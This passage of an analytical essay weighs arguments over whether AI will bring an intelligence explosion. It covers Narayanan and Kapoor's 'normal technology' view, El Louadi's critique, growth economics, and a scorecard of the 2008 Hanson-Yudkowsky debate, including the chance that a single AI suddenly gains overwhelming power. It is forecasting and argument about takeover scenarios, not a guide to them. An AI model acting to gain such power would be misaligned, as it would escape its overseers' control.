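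It's hard to say what would count as evidence against the wider view. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt it, because they expect slow effects even from fast progress. When the AI 2027 team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be much like 2025. They decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because so much depends on what people choose to do. That's a respectable reason, but it leaves readers with few dated predictions to check. They are more definite in predicting that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests, and researchers can test both predictions.

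They also say, in a footnote in the guide, that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and in 2026 Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, expects recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and expects the resulting models to make the supposed limits irrelevant. The two sides therefore disagree most about the middle step, which the account of slow adoption does least to explain.

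### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi (2025) addresses the middle step in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, arguing that there have been "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described it. He writes that no system has shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without people, and that experiments make small gains for a cycle or two before levelling off. People invented every major new architecture between 2023 and 2025. He concludes that progress comes from companies' money and chips rather than from AI itself.

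His narrowest claim has held through 2026. That year's small experiments produced shrinking gains or no clear gain, and nobody has published a case of AI improving itself indefinitely without help. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, still described an AI that could develop its own successor as something people "might soon be able to build".

The claim that AI doesn't contribute to its own progress was already too strong. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system built on its Gemini models, had found a faster way to do one of the calculations used in training Gemini, which cut the training time, though only by 1%. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), which appeared within days of El Louadi's paper, describes AI that rewrites its own code as in its infancy but showing early promise. Anthropic's and METR's figures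 from 2026 point to a much larger contribution. METR's measurements also show Anthropic's progress speeding up in October 2025, a month before El Louadi finished writing that there was no sign of acceleration. However, METR doubts that AI was the main cause of the speed-up at first.

El Louadi's two graphs could not have revealed AI's effect on research. The first shows performance improving smoothly with no bend. But he explains that he calculated the line from the growth in computing power, using a fixed rule for how much each increase should help, rather than plotting test results. The line therefore stays smooth as long as companies keep adding chips at the same rate, whatever effect AI has on research.

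The second graph shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose almost fivefold. Scores can't exceed 100%, so large gains eventually become impossible. Raising a score from 44% to 60% removes 29% of a model's errors, and raising it from 88% to 91.6% removes 30%. Rising costs don't show that change would stay gradual either, since growth can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find. El Louadi's main authority on self-improvement, a review by McKenzie and colleagues, is missing from his list of references.

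If an explosion can start only once AI is good enough to do AI research, then someone who expects one and someone who thinks it impossible would both predict no explosion in 1965, 1985 or 2005. Of the sixty years without an explosion, therefore, only the last few can favour one view over the other. El Louadi himself accepts that the record up to 2025 doesn't rule out a later acceleration.

### Who has to prove what

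Thorstad put the burden of proof on proponents because they make an extraordinary claim. Hanson similarly wrote in 2008 that it was up to Yudkowsky to show why a single AI would suddenly become superpowerful. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view a "historically grounded default".

Which growth trend counts as the default depends on how much history one looks at. Growth in rich countries has been fairly steady over the last century, but economic growth has sped up enormously over the last ten thousand years. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* points out that this speedup could be one continuous acceleration or a few separate growth modes. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* argues that people who don't trust any detailed theory of why growth rose should still give some probability to its rising sharply again.

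Hanson's figures support two very different estimates of how soon another jump will come. There have been two jumps in two million years, to farming and to industry, or one every ten thousand centuries. That puts the chance of another this century at about 0.01%. But if we count in doublings of the economy, the next jump is overdue, because hunting lasted for 8.9 doublings and farming for 7.6, while industry had already passed 9.2 when Hanson wrote. Both estimates use the same history, and we can't choose between them without a theory of what causes the jumps.

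A sceptic can make a stronger case by naming a barrier, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* does with diminishing returns. If machines can do all the work, they can build more machines, and in some growth models output then rapidly grows without limit. But if each addition to the stock of machines adds even slightly less output than the one before, growth eventually slows. Economists have plenty of evidence for this mechanism.

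However, the stock of machines can grow a great deal before diminishing returns stop it. Suppose the first machines produce enough each year to replace twice as many machines as wear out. If doubling the stock multiplies output by 1.41, the stock stops growing at four times its original size. If doubling it multiplies output by 1.93, it stops at about a million times. Returns diminish in both cases, but only the first would look gradual. Sceptics who rely on diminishing returns therefore need a figure for how quickly returns diminish, just as proponents who rely on a feedback loop need one for its strength.

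People often make two short arguments without any figures. One is that there will be no Singularity because nobody knows a mechanism for it. The other is that there will be one because nobody knows of a barrier to it. Both infer what will happen from what people don't know. I think the first is somewhat better, because a Singularity needs several things to go right and one unforeseen obstacle may be enough to prevent it. For example, no law of physics stops airliners from flying faster than sound, and Concorde carried passengers at that speed for 27 years. It stopped in 2003 because it was expensive and noisy and used a lot of fuel, and no other supersonic airliner has replaced it.

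Still, the lack of a known mechanism is a reason only to give the Singularity a low probability, and it becomes a weaker reason as parts of the mechanism become clear. In 2008, AI contributed too little to AI research for anyone to measure. The lack of a mechanism also doesn't support the claim that change will be gradual. A sceptic who tells a government that it has thirty years to adapt is making that claim and has to defend it, unlike one who merely isn't convinced by the Singularity.

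### The 2008 predictions, eighteen years later

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2008 about several things that events have since tested, at least partly.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky was right. Language models learn from text and don't need Cyc. |
| Will emulations of human brains come before other kinds of AI? | Probably | Probably not | Yudkowsky is far ahead. Nobody has emulated a human brain. |
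| Will better algorithms matter much more than more computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson was closer. Developers needed enormous numbers of chips. |
| Will AI projects settle on similar designs and borrow each other's improvements? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson was right. Nearly all the leading language models use some form of the transformer. |

Hanson also accepted the view of most older AI researchers that success without emulation was many decades away. That timeline now looks much too slow. Yudkowsky declined to name a decade.

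Hanson predicted well where he had a tested mechanism. Economists had often seen an industry start with many designs and settle on one, after which improvements spread easily, and he expected the same of AI. Yudkowsky saw that the AI projects of 2008 were incompatible and expected improvements to stay with whoever made them. On this question, Yudkowsky was the one who assumed that a present pattern would continue after its causes changed. But Hanson's preference for many small pieces of knowledge also led him to favour Cyc, so he could still apply a good general principle badly.

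Other claims were too loose to score. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. He meant that someone who knew how could do it, so the fact that no one has yet doesn't refute him. In a 2011 debate, he thought that about ten insights might separate AI from the human level, while Hanson expected progress to depend on a great many small ones. The transformer looks like a big insight, and the improvements since then look like hundreds of small ones, but neither man had said how to count them.

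Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about whether AI would need the knowledge that people have built up over centuries. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games, and Yudkowsky cited this as support for his view that AI would not need that knowledge. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for narrow tools like that. Language models then learned from a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's view better. Neither had said in advance which kind of system would count as evidence, though both could have.

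Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether a single AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. It hasn't happened, but that is very weak evidence for Hanson's view. If the figures were exactly 1% and 10%, Hanson gave a 99% chance that it would never happen and Yudkowsky gave 90%, so even if it never does, the result will favour Hanson by a factor of only 1.1. If it does happen, the result will favour Yudkowsky by a factor of ten.
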